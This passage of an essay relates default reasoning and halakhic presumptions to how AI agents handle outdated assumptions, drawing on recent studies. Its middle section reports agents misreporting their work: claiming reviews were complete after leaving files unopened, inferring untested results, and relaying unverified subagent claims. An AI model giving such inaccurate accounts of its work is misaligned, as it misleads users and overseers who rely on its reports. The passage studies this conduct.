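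Poole also showed that a system can go wrong when it applies a default without tracking what it assumed. In his example, someone remembers that Matt has a broken arm but not which one. Because nothing shows that the left arm in particular is broken, or the right, some systems conclude that he can use each of them. Poole called this "definitely a bug" and traced it to the unstated assumption behind each conclusion, that the arm in question is not the broken one. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (Doerpmund, 1997) argued that John Pollock's theory of reasoning from defeasible grounds fails on the lottery for the same reason as the logics Poole studied.

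One reading of defaults avoids the problem by relying on an agreement that makes silence informative. If a speaker has agreed to say when a bird can't fly, then calling Tweety a bird without saying more amounts to saying that she flies. An agent's software can create a similar arrangement by watching the files and reporting every edit, much like Rav Acha's row of men passing word that the lesion is unchanged. Without such an arrangement, hearing of no edit gives the agent only weak evidence that there was none.

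### What current systems do

*Belief in the Machine*, a 2024 preprint by Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, reported tests of whether language models can distinguish belief from fact. The version published in 2025, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, covers 24 models and 13,000 questions. In one task, a user states a belief and then asks whether he holds it. The right answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true. When the belief was false, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 64.4%, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The models erred by denying, or declining to confirm, that the user held the belief. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* wrongly describes this as a failure to correct the user.

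A later study, Nguyen and Salim's *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026), suggests that much of this comes from models checking whether a claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. The ten open-weight models it tested on the task, using 18 expressions of belief, often did this. For expressions such as "I believe" and "I think", an instruction not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%. So those models, at least, already had most of the ability to identify what a user believes.

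Both studies concern a user's beliefs, so they are only indirect evidence about an agent's own defaults. They still matter for how an agent reads its notes. If a note records that an earlier agent assumed the threshold was 100, the next agent has to distinguish that assumption from what the file contains now.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested outdated memories more directly in *STALE*. They wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark implies that an earlier one is out of date. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The researchers asked each system directly whether the old state still held, and also gave it a request that assumed the old state and an ordinary request that depended on the new one. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall.

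When both remarks concerned the same matter, such as where the user lives, that model recognised 92% of the outdated memories when asked directly. But it rejected the old assumption in only 30% of requests that took it for granted. When the change affected the older memory only indirectly, as the broken leg affects cycling, the figures were 69% and 14%. These indirect cases resemble derived questions, because the system has to infer that one change reopens another matter.

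The team also built a prototype that marks each memory as active or outdated when new information arrives. It marks the current state as unknown if nothing settled has replaced the old one. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, the prototype raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It scored much lower on ordinary requests, with 32% on direct changes and 43% on indirect ones. The same team designed the test and the prototype, so an independent test would be more convincing.

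*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports that the state a model gives when asked may differ from the one its next command relies on, so a correct answer about the current state does not guarantee a correct action. A developer who wants to know whether an agent has taken an update into account therefore has to check its actions as well as its answers.

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI agents keep relying on what they read in a file after the file changes. They prepared 40 questions that agents had to answer from local files, and replaced some facts in the files with false ones. As soon as an agent had read a false passage, they restored the original. With the false text still in context, three models answered 15, 20 and 24 of the 40 questions correctly. All three answered every question correctly when the files did not change.

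An alert that a file had changed raised the scores to 23, 26 and 31. With GLM 5.2, the one model examined more closely, the alert helped mainly when the agent then reread the file. The agent was right in 17 of the 18 cases in which it did so, and in only 6 of the 22 in which it didn't. The team's own system, which either replaces the old text or removes it and makes the agent reread the file, produced 40 correct answers with every model. However, it does not revise summaries, plans or decisions that the agent has already based on the old text.

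The files in this experiment always changed, so the results show how agents cope with a false default but don't measure how often such defaults are false. *STT-Arena* (2026), which tests agents while their surroundings change, also found that one of the main failures was continuing to act on an outdated state.

Agents' reports about their own work are unreliable even when nothing has changed. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 models to review sets of files, then compared each agent's final report with a record of the files it had opened. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5%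 it did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

This is worse than reporting an old reading as current, because the agents had no reading of those files. Their contexts already contained the records needed for an accurate report, so keeping records is not enough if the agent does not consult them before reporting.

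Agents also draw conclusions beyond what they have checked. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) identifies 56 claims in which an agent inferred a further result from a limited test or a completed step. In one case, an agent tested a program without its actual services, then told the user that it should start normally. The program hung when the user tried it.

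Developers have acknowledged some of these problems in their system cards, the reports they publish on how a model behaved in testing. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". In one of them, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Subagents are helpers to which the main agent delegates work. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviours. The subagent problem resembles the one Maimonides addressed when he barred witnesses from testifying on the word of others. An agent can avoid it by saying which claims came from a subagent and whether it has checked them.

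### Would good probabilities be enough?

A system with calibrated probabilities, meaning that 95% of the statements it considers 95% likely are true, might seem to need no separate category of policy. It would store a 95% chance that the threshold is still 100 and weigh the loss from being wrong. If opening the file counts as a loss of one unit, the check is worth making whenever acting on a wrong number would lose more than 20. An error in a draft that the agent can discard might lose two units, while a false promise to a customer might lose 200. Based on the arithmetic alone, the agent would go ahead with the draft and check before making the promise.

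Poole reports a similar answer to the lottery paradox. A system that uses probabilities can assign each ticket a high probability of losing without concluding that it will lose. It therefore has no such conclusions to combine into the claim that every ticket will lose, and it gives that claim a probability of zero.

The objection holds for an ideal system. An agent with accurate probabilities for every combination of its assumptions, and accurate estimates of the harm each mistake would cause, could calculate the right policy from those figures. The policy would then be a result of the calculation rather than a separate category.

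One reason to keep the category in practice is that these figures take a lot of work to get. Ten true-or-false defaults have 1,024 possible combinations, so fully describing their probabilities takes 1,023 separate numbers unless someone knows how the defaults are related. Someone also has to find out how often each kind of file changes. Reopening a file, or comparing its version with the one on record, is usually much less work.

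*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes an easy check of this kind. A command sometimes takes effect even though the agent receives an error message, and repeating it would duplicate the action. The software checks whether the command worked before letting the agent try again, so it doesn't have to estimate how often error messages are misleading.

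The other reason is traceability. If an answer that rests on ten defaults turns out to be wrong, a developer cannot tell from the 60% figure which default failed. With a label recording that the answer used the settings file as it stood at 10:02, the developer knows where to look and which other answers to withdraw. A good probabilistic model also records what depends on what, but that is the same kind of record as de Kleer's labels. An agent can store a probability and a label together, and it needs the label to correct its mistakes.

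### Where the comparison breaks down

Halakhic presumptions bind by authority, even where the odds are no better than even, as with the thrown divorce document. An AI agent's default assumption that a file hasn't changed has no such authority, so it is justified only while files of that kind rarely change, which developers can measure. If a settings file changes every hour, the agent should no longer assume that yesterday's reading is current.

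An agent can also usually check again, whereas nobody may ever learn where the document fell. The agent's default starts from an observation, but relying on it hours later means estimating how often such files change. The default therefore best fits Abraham Danzig's rule for estimates, that people should check when they easily can.

The view that a presumption settles a doubt in law has a counterpart where software itself defines a status. For example, a login session may count as valid until it expires or the server ends it, and other programs can rely on that validity in every further step, regardless of who is at the keyboard. The view has no counterpart for the file's contents, because no ruling can change the number in a file.

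Developers can also give an old description more authority than they intend. Many coding agents begin by reading an instruction file that records a project's conventions. If the project has since changed, the file might specify one way of printing messages while all the existing code uses another. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents mostly follow the outdated file, and attributes this to their receiving the file as an instruction but the code only as tool output. Across 40 projects and two agents, adding one sentence led the agents to follow the code in nine out of ten choices. A halakhic presumption, by contrast, gives way once someone shows that the thing has changed.
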